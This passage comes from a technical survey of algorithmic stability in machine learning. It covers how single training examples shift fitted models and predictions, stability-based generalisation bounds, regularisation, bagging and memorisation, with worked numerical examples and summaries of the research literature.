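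Two experiments by the same researchers suggest that the pattern holds somewhat beyond the cases the proof covers. One uses Gaussian data with 65,536 examples and 512 parameters, which breaks the assumption that d is far below √n, since √n is only 256. The other fits a logistic regression to film reviews, using features from the language model BERT. In both, the researchers removed random sets of examples and refitted the model. The Newton step and the rescaled estimate with the n/(n − k) correction were substantially more accurate than the plain influence function, especially for large removals. But random removal is the mildest test, because it rarely removes all the examples that constrain the fit in one direction.

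## Why the best-fitting model can change abruptly

Influence functions and Newton steps assume that the fit moves smoothly as an example loses weight. Sometimes the fit jumps, or moves so far that a single example determines the result. This can happen when two models are nearly tied, when the loss is almost flat in some direction, or when several models share the lowest loss and a selection rule picks one.

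### Near-ties

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, disagree on every input and are each right half the time. On 100 training examples, the number that A gets right behaves like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, so A and B tie at 50 errors each in about 8% of samples. Suppose also that ERM breaks ties in favour of A. After a tie, deleting any one of the 50 examples that A gets right leaves B with fewer errors, so ERM selects B and every prediction reverses. Across all samples of 100, replacing a random example with a fresh one changes the selected classifier about 4% of the time.

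These two functions are enough to rule out uniform stability, which limits how much any one example can change the loss at any point. Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, show this for ERM over any finite class, provided that it doesn't return the same classifier for every dataset. Suppose a training set on which ERM picks A is converted, one example at a time, into one on which ERM picks B. At some step, changing a single example must switch the choice, which changes the 0–1 loss by 1 at any point where A and B disagree. This happens however large n is, so more data doesn't improve the bound. The same reasoning applies to every procedure that outputs only yes-or-no classifiers, unless its output is the same for every dataset.

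Uniform stability counts every possible training set, including very improbable ones. Kutin and Niyogi therefore also consider a weaker condition that allows a small probability of failure over the random draw of the data. If one classifier in a finite class has strictly the lowest true risk, the probability that replacing one example changes ERM's choice falls exponentially with n. The chance of an exact tie shows how much difference a real gap makes:

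| Training examples | Both right 50% of the time | One right 55%, the other 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.017% |
| 10,000 | 0.80% | about 1 in 10²⁴ |

The values in the middle column fall like 1/√n. In the last column, a gap of Δ in true risk multiplies the chance of a tie by a further factor of about exp(−nΔ²/2). This factor has little effect until n is well above 1/Δ². With 10,000 examples, a gap of one percentage point lowers the chance of a tie only from 0.80% to 0.48%. The exponential factor therefore does little to prevent ties when the leading candidates differ by a fraction of a point, and a large class may contain many such candidates.

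### Flat directions

The fitted model can also move a long way without switching between competing models, if an example's gradient has a component along a nearly flat direction of the loss. The fit moves along each of the Hessian's d perpendicular eigenvectors by about the gradient's component in that direction divided by the curvature there.

A regression with no intercept predicts an outcome as θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are readings from two thermometers that nearly always agree. Two of its four training records have readings (10.1, 9.9), two have (9.9, 10.1), and all four have the outcome 20. The coefficients (1, 1) fit them perfectly. If the outcome of one (10.1, 9.9) record changes from 20 to 21, the least-squares coefficients become (2.26, −0.24), so a 5% change in one outcome turns the second coefficient negative.

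Raising both coefficients together changes every prediction a lot, and the curvature in that direction is 800. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount hardly changes any prediction, because the readings are almost equal, so the curvature in that direction is only 0.08. The altered record adds a gradient of about 14.1 in the steep direction and 0.14 in the flat one. Dividing each gradient by its curvature gives a movement of 0.018 in the steep direction and 1.77 in the flat one, which is about a hundred times larger.

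For a new case with readings (10, 10), the prediction changes only from 20 to 20.25. If the thermometers disagree and read (11, 9), it changes from 20 to 22.75. The change in the model matters mainly for unusual cases like the second, so a test set of ordinary cases would barely show it.

When the loss is nearly flat, a small change in it can move the minimiser arbitrarily far. Bounja, Laayouni and Sakat (2026), in *A Mosco sufficient condition for intrinsic stability*, use the loss ½(εθ − 1)², which comes from one example with input ε and outcome 1. As ε approaches zero, the loss at any fixed θ approaches ½, but the minimiser 1/ε diverges. Changing the input from 0.01 to −0.01 moves the minimiser from 100 to −100.

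### Several minimisers and one selection rule

When several models share the lowest training loss, the data don't determine which one the analyst gets. Kutin and Niyogi give an example with inputs between 0 and 1 and a classifier that answers "yes" at or above some threshold. Suppose the largest "no" input is 0.4 and the smallest "yes" input is 0.6. Any threshold above 0.4 and up to 0.6 makes no training errors. Their selection rule places the threshold within this gap according to the average of all the inputs. If the average is 0.5, the threshold is halfway across the gap, at 0.5.

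Under this rule, nearly any change to any input moves the threshold. If one of 100 inputs rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the average rises by 0.002 and the threshold by 0.0004. The classifier's answer reverses for any new input between the old and new thresholds, though few inputs will fall there. A rule that always uses the midpoint of the gap would not move the threshold, because only the examples at 0.4 and 0.6 affect it. Kutin and Niyogi prove a bound for maximum-margin classifiers which implies that, under the midpoint rule, a random replacement changes the model with probability at most 4/(n + 1). Both rules perform ERM on the same data, so the difference in sensitivity comes entirely from the choice of rule.

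Bounja and colleagues separate the two sources of instability by studying the whole set of minimisers of a convex loss. Suppose a sequence of datasets approaches a final dataset, and minimisers for those datasets converge to some model. They call the problem stable if that model must also be a minimiser for the final dataset. They prove that the problem is stable if the minimisers along the sequence stay within a bounded region and the losses approach the final loss in a sense called Mosco convergence. Mosco convergence requires that a model's loss on the final dataset is no higher than the lower limit of the losses of any models approaching it along the sequence. It also requires that every model can be approached by models whose losses are, in the limit, no higher than its own.

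They also bound the distance from a new minimiser to the set of old minimisers when the loss grows at least quadratically away from that set. Suppose a model at distance r from the set has an average loss at least μr²/2 above the minimum, and changing the data shifts the average loss by at most ε at every model in the relevant region. A new minimiser's average loss on the old data is then within 2ε of the old minimum, so the new minimiser lies within 2√(ε/μ) of some old minimiser.

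This stability holds in one direction only: new minimisers must be close to old ones, but an old minimiser may have no new one near it. For example, any point from 2 to 3 is a median of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding the entry 100 with even a tiny positive weight makes 3 the only minimiser, while adding −100 instead makes 2 the only minimiser. Both values were minimisers before, so the set is stable, but a rule that returns one number must jump in at least one of the two cases. An unstable output therefore doesn't show that the underlying problem is unstable in this sense.

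The condition on boundedness can fail in ordinary regression. Suppose the two thermometers give identical readings in every record and the outcome is always three times the reading. Every pair of coefficients that sums to 3 fits perfectly, however large the coefficients, and a rule that picks the shortest vector returns (1.5, 1.5). Adding one record with readings (10.1, 9.9) and outcome 31 leaves (6.5, −3.5) as the only minimiser. If the readings in that record were (10.001, 9.999) instead, with the same outcome, the only minimiser would be (501.5, −498.5). Both pairs were already minimisers on the original data, but those data put no limit on how far one new record could move the fit.

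### A stable set of good models

An analyst seldom needs the exact minimum, since a model with slightly higher training error may predict just as well. The Rashomon set contains every model whose training objective is within some tolerance ε of the lowest. The name comes from the "Rashomon effect", a term the statistician Leo Breiman used in 2001 for many different models fitting the same data about equally well.

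Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove that the Rashomon set changes little between similar datasets. If K of n examples change, every model in the old set at tolerance ε is in the new set at tolerance ε + 2K/n. The proof extends the M/n argument for a steady minimum. Under 0–1 loss, changing K examples changes each model's error by at most K/n and the lowest error by at most K/n, so the gap between them grows by at most 2K/n. For example, with 51 "yes" outcomes out of 101, the constant "yes" and "no" classifiers are both within one percentage point of the minimum error. Both remain so if one "yes" outcome becomes a "no", although ERM's choice switches from the "yes" classifier to the "no" classifier.

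Hsu and colleagues also recomputed Rashomon sets on four datasets after changing some of the examples, widening the tolerance as in the theorem. More than 80% of the models remained when 6% of the data changed, and the sets were nearly identical when 2% changed. The theorem is most useful for small changes. Changing one example in 1,000 widens the tolerance by 0.2 percentage points, but changing 6% of the data widens it by 12 points, and typical tolerances are only 1 to 3 points.

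The set of good models can change more if the standard for inclusion stays fixed. Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025), in *Data as a Lever*, compared datasets that differ only in how a developer fills in missing values. They kept every model whose training loss was below the same threshold and counted the people in a test set who received conflicting predictions from at least two of those models. In an income-prediction task, the share was 14% with one way of filling in the values and 24% with another. The datasets differed in many records, so this isn't a leave-one-out effect, but it shows that routine data preparation can change how many people's predictions depend on the choice of model.

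### What happens to individual predictions

A stable set of good models doesn't protect someone whose prediction depends on which of those models the developer deploys. In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) asked how often one person's prediction depends on whether another person is in the training data. For a given person and training set, they define leave-one-out unfairness as the most that removing one training example can change the probability that the model predicts any particular class for that person. The probability is over the random choices made during training. With those choices fixed, the measure is 1 if removing some example changes the person's prediction and 0 otherwise.

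In one experiment, researchers trained small neural networks on five datasets covering credit risk, income, seizures, clothing images and pairs of faces. For each dataset they trained a baseline model and 100 more (50 for faces), each with a different training example removed. They fixed the seed and turned off random variation in the graphics processors, so that the removed example would be the only difference. The share of people or images whose prediction changed in at least one comparison ranged from about 4% to about 77%, with the highest share for faces. It was about 7% for credit risk and 10% for income. Every removal changed the prediction for at least one other person or image.

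These shares combine the effects of many removals, so they are higher than the share a typical single removal affects. They are also lower bounds on the share that some removal could affect, since the researchers tried only a sample of the possible removals. The face result is less certain because the training program generated pairs of faces as it ran, which introduced another source of variation. A smaller experiment with fixed pairs gave similar results but lower accuracy.

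Removing one record from the income data changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset. The record described a 39-year-old man with an 11th-grade education who worked in the service industry. Removing it reversed the prediction for a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a college degree, whose record has no obvious connection to his. The network trained on the full data had predicted, with a confidence of 0.87, that she earned more than $50,000.

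A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how many of its predictions changed. The credit model was 75% accurate on test data and did 25 percentage points better on its training data, while the income model was 84% accurate with a gap of about 3 points. Yet a larger share of the income model's predictions changed. Linear models trained on the same datasets were much less sensitive, except on faces, where a linear model was unsuitable. Most of the linear models' predictions that changed were already close to 50% confidence. The sensitivity therefore doesn't depend on the data alone, although these 2021 experiments don't establish how common it is in much larger networks.

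Outcomes can also vary by chance while the people in the dataset stay the same. A borrower with a 10% risk of missing a payment might pay on time or might not, and the training data record only what happened. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) study the models that would result if chance had produced different outcomes. They define a person's "regret" as the variance of that person's predicted probability across such models. To estimate it, they fit a model, then repeatedly use its predicted probabilities to draw a new outcome for every training example and refit. They then calculate the variance of each person's predictions across the refitted models.

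Redrawing the labels changes many of them at once, so it measures a broader sensitivity than a leave-one-out effect does, but the mathematics is similar. In logistic regression, the loss on the redrawn labels has gradient g at the original parameters, and refitting moves the parameters by about −H⁻¹g. For a person with input x and predicted probability p, the regret is therefore approximately p²(1 − p)² xᵀH⁻¹x. It tends to be larger when p is near one half and when x lies along a flat direction of the loss.

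Small groups often create such directions. If everyone in a group has the same features and no other group shares any of them, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/m for a group of size m. With p = 0.5, the standard deviation of the prediction is half a percentage point for a group of 10,000 and five points for a group of 100. In George and colleagues' experiment on about 41,000 bank marketing records, three rare categories, with 14, 16 and 80 records, made the Hessian nearly flat in some directions. The formula was much less accurate for these records than for the rest, and the resampling method usually underestimated the largest regrets.

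The researchers also applied the resampling method to about 13 million American home loans from 2020 to mid-2024, using boosted decision trees to predict whether a borrower would fall 30 days behind on payments. For 98% of the loans, the estimated regret was below 0.0001, which corresponds to a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The largest estimate was 0.022, a standard deviation of about 15 points. High regret was more common among borrowers who had fallen behind. These estimates treat the fitted model's probabilities as correct, so they can miss variation that a better model would reveal.

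### When equal accuracy is not enough

Choosing arbitrarily between equally accurate models is defensible. When two yes-or-no classifiers disagree about a case, exactly one of them is right. If they are equally accurate, each is right in half of the disputed cases, so switching from one to the other corrects as many errors as it introduces. Accuracy also limits how often they can disagree. Two classifiers that are each wrong 1% of the time can disagree on at most 2% of cases, while two with the income network's error rate of about 16% could disagree on up to 32%. If all errors are equally serious and nobody needs a reason for an individual decision, the choice makes no difference on average.

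Those conditions often fail. When half of all applicants would repay, a model that approves everyone and one that rejects everyone are equally accurate, but their errors have very different consequences for the lender and the applicants. Equal accuracy on a test set also provides little information about unusual inputs, such as cases where the two thermometers disagree. And an arbitrary choice can repeatedly burden the same people, since regret is highest in small groups and near the decision boundary.

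Black and Fredrikson accept that arbitrary predictions may be tolerable when little depends on them. They object to them when someone has to justify the decision, as when police use a face match as grounds for an arrest or a lender must explain a refusal. Neither the police nor the lender could give the presence of a stranger's record in the training data as a reason.

Whether consistency is desirable also depends on how many institutions make the decision. According to Ganesh and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and Lee (2025) favour using different models when a decision involves value judgements or several decision-makers. If every lender uses the same arbitrary model, an applicant it rejects cannot get a loan from any of them. Gur-Arieh and Lee prefer a consistent answer for factual questions, or when there is only one decision-maker, even if the model was chosen arbitrarily.

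A patient would reasonably expect equally good models to give the same diagnosis from the same scan. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that with any single diagnostic model, some patients' results depended only on the seed. One remedy is to train several models and combine their predictions by vote. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) add a statistical test that withholds the prediction when the vote is too close. At a 5% significance level, ten models in a two-class problem would have to split at least 9 to 1 to give a prediction. They trained ensembles of ten networks that differed in their seeds or in one training example. On seven datasets, different ensembles never gave conflicting predictions when both made one, and in most cases they withheld between 1% and 5% of predictions.

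Someone still has to decide the withheld cases, and models can agree on a wrong answer. In the diagnostic study, models agreed more often on cases they classified correctly, but they also agreed on some wrong diagnoses. This suggests that they shared a bias, which voting among them would not correct.

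## Regularisation, stability guarantees and their cost

A penalty on large parameters makes a fitted model less sensitive to single examples because it adds curvature to the loss in every direction, including the nearly flat ones. In the thermometer regression, changing one of the four outcomes moved the coefficients from (1, 1) to (2.26, −0.24), because the summed loss had a curvature of only 0.08 in one direction. If we add the penalty λ(θ₁² + θ₂²) to the average loss, with λ = 0.1, the curvature of the summed loss increases by 2nλ = 0.8 in every direction, from 0.08 to 0.88 in the nearly flat one. The same change of outcome then moves the coefficients only from (0.999, 0.999) to (1.13, 0.90).

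The penalty shrinks a real difference between the coefficients just as it shrinks a spurious one. If the true coefficients were 2.26 and −0.24 and the outcomes had no noise, the penalised fit would again be (1.13, 0.90), and the real difference of 2.5 would shrink to one eleventh of its size.

### Average and worst-case stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff define several kinds of stability, which differ mainly in what they average over. An algorithm has hypothesis stability β if, for each i, the average size of ℓ(θ̂, z) − ℓ(θ̂₋ᵢ, z) over random training sets and a fresh example z is at most β. Uniform stability β requires the size of this difference to be at most β for every training set, every i and every z.

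The nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the closest training input, has good hypothesis stability but the worst possible uniform stability. Deleting a training example can change the prediction at a fresh input only if that example was the closest one, which has probability 1/n. Under 0–1 loss, the classifier's hypothesis stability is therefore at most 1/n. But deleting an example can reverse the prediction at that example's own location, so the uniform stability is 1.

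Any procedure that outputs only yes or no has this problem with uniform stability unless it ignores its data, as the case of two competing classifiers showed. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid it with classifiers that output a score and predict "yes" when the score is positive. They replace 0–1 loss with a loss that is 1 when the score is on the wrong side of zero and falls linearly to 0 as the score reaches a distance w on the right side. If deleting an example moves every score by at most β, this loss changes by at most β/w. However, correct answers with scores within w of zero now count as partial errors.

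### Why a penalty limits the effect of one example

Let F(θ) be the average training loss plus λ‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. Assume that each example's loss is convex and that moving the parameters a distance s changes that loss by at most Ls. Let F₋ᵢ be the same objective without example i's term. Bousquet and Elisseeff still divide by n after the deletion, so the penalty keeps the same weight relative to each remaining example. Let D be the distance between θ̂, the minimiser of F, and θ̂₋ᵢ, the minimiser of F₋ᵢ.

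The penalty makes both objectives strongly convex. Moving a distance s away from the minimiser raises the objective by at least λs², so

F(θ̂₋ᵢ) − F(θ̂) ≥ λD²

F₋ᵢ(θ̂) − F₋ᵢ(θ̂₋ᵢ) ≥ λD²

Now add the two lines. F and F₋ᵢ differ only by the term ℓ(θ, zᵢ)/n, so everything else on the left cancels:

[ℓ(θ̂₋ᵢ, zᵢ) − ℓ(θ̂, zᵢ)] / n ≥ 2λD²

The left-hand side is at most LD/n, because the two parameter settings are a distance D apart. Hence 2λD² ≤ LD/n, and dividing by 2λD gives

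D ≤ L / (2λn)

The loss at any point z changes by at most L times this distance, so the algorithm has uniform stability β = L²/(2λn). This agrees with the constant in Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem. For a linear predictor, L is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, multiplied by the length of the longest input.

The constant cannot be improved in general. With one parameter and the loss −xθ, where x is either 1 or −1, the minimiser is the average of the x values divided by 2λ. Deleting one value moves it by exactly 1/(2λn).

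*Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (Oberman, 2026) applies this argument to learning from a few labelled examples among many unlabelled ones. The penalty grows when the model gives different scores to inputs that could be altered copies of the same original, such as two crops of one photograph. Removing one of n labels changes the score at that example by at most a constant times Kᵢᵢ/(2λn), where Kᵢᵢ depends on the example's position among the others. The bound is therefore tighter for some examples than for others, much as leverage varies between points in a regression.

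### Leave-one-out error and training error

Leave-one-out cross-validation on n examples tests each model on the one example left out of its training set, so the model's loss on that example equals its true risk on average. The leave-one-out error is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples, and an almost unbiased estimate for a model trained on all n.

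An unbiased estimate can still be far off on a particular dataset. Suppose a procedure predicts whichever of "yes" and "no" is more common in 100 training outcomes, and the outcomes are fair coin tosses. The true error is always 50%. If the sample contains exactly 50 of each, deleting a "yes" makes "no" the majority and deleting a "no" makes "yes" the majority, so every held-out prediction is wrong and the leave-one-out error is 100%. This happens in 8% of samples. In the other 92%, the leave-one-out error equals the training error, which averages 45.7%. The leave-one-out error therefore averages exactly 50% over all samples, although it never equals 50% in any one sample.

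Hypothesis stability limits such failures. For losses between 0 and M, Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true risk ≤ leave-one-out error + √[(M² + 6Mnβ) / (2nδ)]

For the nearest-neighbour classifier with 10,000 examples, β is at most 1/10,000, and the last term is about 0.084 at 95% confidence. The classifier makes no errors on its training data (as long as no input appears with two labels), so its training error is uninformative, but its leave-one-out error is still informative. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, cite this case in response to the concern that stability is not useful for modern models that fit their training data perfectly.

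### A guarantee for training error

Uniform stability makes the training error a usable estimate of the true risk. A training example zᵢ and a fresh example z′ from the same distribution are interchangeable, so the average loss on zᵢ of a model trained with zᵢ equals the average loss on z′ of a model trained with z′ in its place. The expected gap between the true risk and the training error is therefore the average difference between the losses on z′ of two models, one trained with zᵢ and the other with z′ in its place. Replacing one example changes a loss by at most 2β, so the expected gap is at most 2β.

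A guarantee for the dataset at hand also has to limit how far the gap strays from its average. Replacing one example changes the true risk by at most 2β and the training risk by at most 2β + M/n, and hence the gap by at most 4β + M/n. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result, says that a quantity that n independent inputs can each change by at most c exceeds its average by more than c√(n ln(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ. Putting the pieces together gives Bousquet and Elisseeff's main bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

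true risk ≤ training risk + 2β + (4nβ + M) √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

If L = 1 and M = 1, then β = 1/(2λn). With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.0122. For λ = 0.1, β is 0.0005 and the factor 4nβ + M is 21, so the true risk exceeds the training risk by at most about 0.26. For λ = 0.01, the factor is 201 and the bound is about 2.5, which is useless because no loss exceeds 1. Reducing the bound to 0.26 at this λ would take about 900,000 examples.

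A penalty strong enough for a useful bound may be too strong for good predictions. Suppose the best parameters have length at most 1. Since θ̂ minimises the penalised objective, its expected training risk is at most λ above the lowest true risk. Stability adds at most 2β = 1/(λn), so the model's expected true risk is within

λ + 1/(λn)

of the best possible. This is smallest at λ = 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 examples, and the expected excess is then at most 0.02. At λ = 0.1 the same formula allows an excess of 0.101. In this example, the 2002 bound therefore fails at exactly the penalty that theory recommends.

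### Sharper bounds

The bound is weak because of the last step of its proof. At λ = 0.1 the expected gap is at most 0.001, but the bound is 0.26, because under McDiarmid's inequality the small effects of n examples can add up to about √n times one effect. If γ is the most that replacing one example can change any loss, then γ ≤ 2β. When γ is about 1/√n, the 2002 bound does not shrink as the dataset grows.

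Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, replaced √n·γ with √γ in the high-probability bound, for losses between 0 and 1. They also proved that the average squared gap is at most 16γ² + 2/n. Their follow-up, *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019), made the dependence on γ linear apart from logarithmic factors. An algorithm with γ of about 1/√n therefore has nearly the same guarantee as one that returns the same function whatever the data. Bousquet and colleagues simplified the proof and removed one of the logarithms, leaving a single log n.

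Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed that last factor. For losses between 0 and M, the gap is now at most a constant times

γ log(1/δ) + M√[log(1/δ)/n]

The proof splits each example's contribution into a part that depends on that example alone and a part that depends on its interaction with the others. The interaction parts give the first term. The parts that depend on a single example are independent and average out in the usual way, which gives the second term.

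No bound that uses only γ, M and n can have a better order. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, constructs a stable learner whose gap reaches this size, up to a constant factor, at every confidence level in the usual range. The learner tracks many random features, each +1 or −1, that have no predictive value. In rare samples, one feature is +1 for at least five-eighths of the training examples. The learner then gives that feature weight, increasing it so gradually that no single example changes any loss by more than γ. This weight lowers the training loss but not the true risk. The construction needs a number of features exponential in n, so a particular optimiser or a low-dimensional model may do much better, but proving this would require more information than its stability constant.

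The bound with the best order is not always the smallest. The table evaluates three of the bounds for M = 1 and L = 1, using their proven constants. In the 2018 row, Chebyshev's inequality converts the average squared gap into a probability. The 2026 row is based on a similar conversion with higher powers of the gap.

| Bound on the gap | n = 10,000, λ = 0.1, 95% confidence | n = 10,000, λ = 0.01, 95% confidence | n = 100 million, λ = 0.0001, 99.9999% confidence |
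|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.26 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 2018, average squared gap | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 2026 | 0.33 | 2.8 | 0.13 |

The 2018 result is the most useful of the three at 95% confidence and gives a meaningful guarantee even at λ = 0.01. The 2026 bound is the smallest only in the last column, where the dataset is huge and the allowed chance of failure is one in a million.

All these bounds include a term of about M/√n, the ordinary sampling error in estimating a risk from n examples, which stability cannot remove. This limit does not apply to the excess risk, which is how much worse the model is than the best one in the class. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) uses uniform stability to bound the excess risk at a rate of (log n)/n, under an extra condition on how the losses vary.

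The proof that β is small requires a convex loss, so it does not cover large neural networks, whose losses are nonconvex. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that uniform stability is easy to use in proofs because it requires the same limit to hold for every dataset and every test point, but that this requirement may be too strict for large nonconvex models.

### Stability and learnability

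A problem is learnable if some procedure's expected true risk approaches the lowest achievable in the class as n grows, at a rate that holds for every data distribution. Whether learnability requires stability depends on whether the claim is about ERM or learning in general.

*Statistical Learning* (Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues, 2002; journal version 2006) shows that a form of stability is both necessary and sufficient for ERM to approach the lowest risk. In classification and regression, a problem is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds, and uniform convergence ensures that every ERM rule approaches that risk. Every ERM rule for a learnable classification problem is therefore stable in an average sense. ERM over finite classes can meet this condition without being uniformly stable, because the average allows rare datasets on which one example reverses everything.

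*Stability Properties of Empirical Risk Minimization Over Donsker Classes* shows that, in a Donsker class, all the models whose training risk is within a tolerance much smaller than 1/√n of the minimum become close to one another as n grows, with probability approaching 1. A class is Donsker if the errors of the empirical risks, multiplied by √n, behave like a Gaussian process over the whole class. The result holds even when several models share the lowest true risk, because chance differences of about 1/√n usually separate such models in the training data. This is also why the probability of an exact tie between two equally good classifiers falls at a rate of about 1/√n.

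Outside classification and regression, ERM can fail on a learnable problem. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues give a convex example in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (2010). The parameters form a vector of length at most 1. Each training example reveals a random half of the coordinates, and its loss is the length of the revealed part of the vector. The zero vector is best, with a loss of 0. But with 10 examples and more than 1,024 coordinates, there is a better than 63% chance that some coordinate is never revealed. A vector of length 1 along that coordinate has zero training loss but a true risk of ½. The zero vector also has zero training loss, so a tie-breaking rule could happen to choose it. To rule this out, they add a small term to the loss that makes the minimiser unique, and show that in infinitely many dimensions this minimiser is bad however large the sample.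 A squared-length penalty that weakens at the right rate as n grows solves the problem, by the stability argument above.

Their general theorem is that a problem is learnable if and only if some stable rule exists whose training risk approaches the minimum as n grows. The theorem does not imply that ERM is such a rule, or that every successful rule is stable. They give an example of a rule that learns successfully but is neither stable nor close to the lowest training risk.

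The stability in this theorem is also easy to obtain. One step of the proof applies any successful rule to only √n of the n examples. With 10,000 examples, the rule would use 100 and ignore 9,900. Replacing an ignored example has no effect, so the average effect of a replacement is small even if each of the 100 matters a great deal. If the rule may make random choices, the effect can provably be small for every single example.

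### Stability from short training and from averaging

A penalty is not the only source of stability. Stochastic gradient descent updates the parameters using one randomly chosen example at a time, and Hardt, Recht and Singer showed in 2016 that stopping it early has a similar effect. Suppose two runs start from the same point and choose examples in the same order, but one example differs between their datasets. When both runs use a shared example, a small enough step on a smooth convex loss never moves them further apart. When they reach the example that differs, they can separate by at most 2ηL, where η is the step size. Each step has a 1/n chance of using it, so after T steps the expected difference in any loss is at most

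2ηL²T / n

With L = 1, n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, one pass through the data gives a bound of 0.02, and 100 passes give 2, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. Training for T steps has the same guarantee as a penalty with λ = 1/(2ηT). Feldman and Vondrak note that limiting the total of the step sizes limits how low the training error can go, and a penalty has a similar effect. In a nonconvex problem, a step on a shared example can push the two runs apart, so the argument gives much weaker bounds for neural networks.

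Averaging over resampled datasets needs no convexity. Leo Breiman introduced bagging in 1996 as a practical way to reduce the variability of a procedure by training it on many random samples of the data and combining the results. Suppose each model's training set includes every example independently with probability p, and the final prediction is the average over all such models, each predicting a number between 0 and 1. Deleting example i leaves the average over the models that did not use it. A model's output can't be strongly correlated with the presence of many different examples at once, because those presences are independent and share one limited variance. The sum over all examples of the squared change in a given prediction is therefore at most

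p / [4(1 − p)]

For p = ½, the limit is ¼ for any dataset size, so at most 25 examples can each change a given prediction by 0.1 or more when deleted alone. Soloff, Barber and Willett prove guarantees of this kind for any underlying procedure, including neural networks, in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2024).

The guarantee still allows one particular example to move a prediction by up to ½. Making p smaller lowers that limit, since an example cannot move the average by more than p, but each model then learns from less data. At p = 0.01, deleting an example moves a prediction by at most 0.01, but each model is trained on only about 100 of 10,000 examples. The predictions of a practical ensemble of ten or a hundred models also vary with the random choice of subsets.

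### Rare cases and the need to memorise

Bousquet and Elisseeff observed that a uniformly stable algorithm has to depart significantly from ERM and accept some training errors. Accepting them is harmless if the errors are noise, but Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that it harms generalisation when the data contain many rare cases.

Suppose 80% of cases are of common types that any reasonable model labels correctly, and the other 20% are spread evenly over 10,000 rare types. Each type has one of ten labels, and nothing about one rare type helps to predict another's label. In a training set of 10,000 examples, about 1,640 rare types appear exactly once, and together they account for 3.3% of future cases. A model that memorises their labels gets all of these future cases right, so its overall accuracy is 2.9 percentage points higher than that of a model that guesses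 and gets a tenth of them right. About 8,190 rare types never appear in training, and no method can do better than guess on those.

A model that remembers the label of a type seen only once depends on a single example. Feldman defines an example's memorisation score as the probability, over the random choices in training, that the trained model predicts its label correctly, minus the same probability when that example is left out of training. If the algorithm has uniform stability β for the probability of error, no score can exceed β. With β = 0.001, the model is right on a type seen once at most 10.1% of the time, against 10% for guessing, so it loses nearly all of the 2.9 points. Hypothesis stability does not rule out memorisation, because deleting a random example rarely affects the prediction for a random new case.

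In practice, a learner cannot distinguish unusual examples of a rare type that will appear again from errors and one-off oddities. Feldman's theorem therefore treats the frequencies of types as random. If their distribution has a long enough tail, a type seen once has an average future frequency of about 1/n, so each such example that the model fails to fit adds about 1/n to its expected error. Fitting an error or a one-off oddity adds little error by comparison, because nothing like it is likely to appear again.

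The argument holds only if rare types cannot be predicted from the rest of the data. If a rare breed of dog looks enough like common breeds for a model to recognise it as a dog, the model does not need to memorise its photograph. How much real data resembles the 10,000 unrelated types is an empirical question.

### Measuring memorisation

The average memorisation score equals training accuracy minus leave-one-out accuracy, because these are the averages of the first and second probabilities over all training examples. Leave-one-out accuracy is close to test accuracy on average, so the gap between training and test accuracy estimates the average score without any refitting. By this estimate, the average score was about 0.25 for Black and Fredrikson's credit network and 0.03 for their income network, even though the income network's predictions were more sensitive to single removals. Memorisation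 measures how much a training example affects the model's prediction for that same example, which can differ greatly from its effect on predictions for other examples.

Finding which examples a model memorises by refitting it without each of 50,000 images, several times each to average over seeds, would take far too much computation. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. They scored each image by the difference in accuracy on it between the models that had trained on it and those that hadn't, so every model contributed to every image's score. They trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 on the much larger ImageNet. For CIFAR-100, about 2,800 models include a given image and 1,200 leave it out, so the standard error of its score is at most about 0.017.

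They used the same models to estimate how much each training image helps with each test image. They looked for pairs in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 0.15. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, or 8.9% of the test set. For 774 of those test images, only one training image had an effect that large. ImageNet had 1,641 pairs, involving 2.9% of its test images. In many pairs the two images were strikingly similar, as the account of rare types would predict. These results are direct evidence that some correct predictions depend on a single memorised example, although they concern a minority of test images.

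The scores describe training on 70% of the data, so they can differ from leave-one-out effects on the full dataset. Suppose two identical photographs are the only examples of a rare type. Deleting one from the full dataset changes little because the other remains. But a random 70% subset omits the other photograph 30% of the time, so each can receive a score of up to about 0.3.

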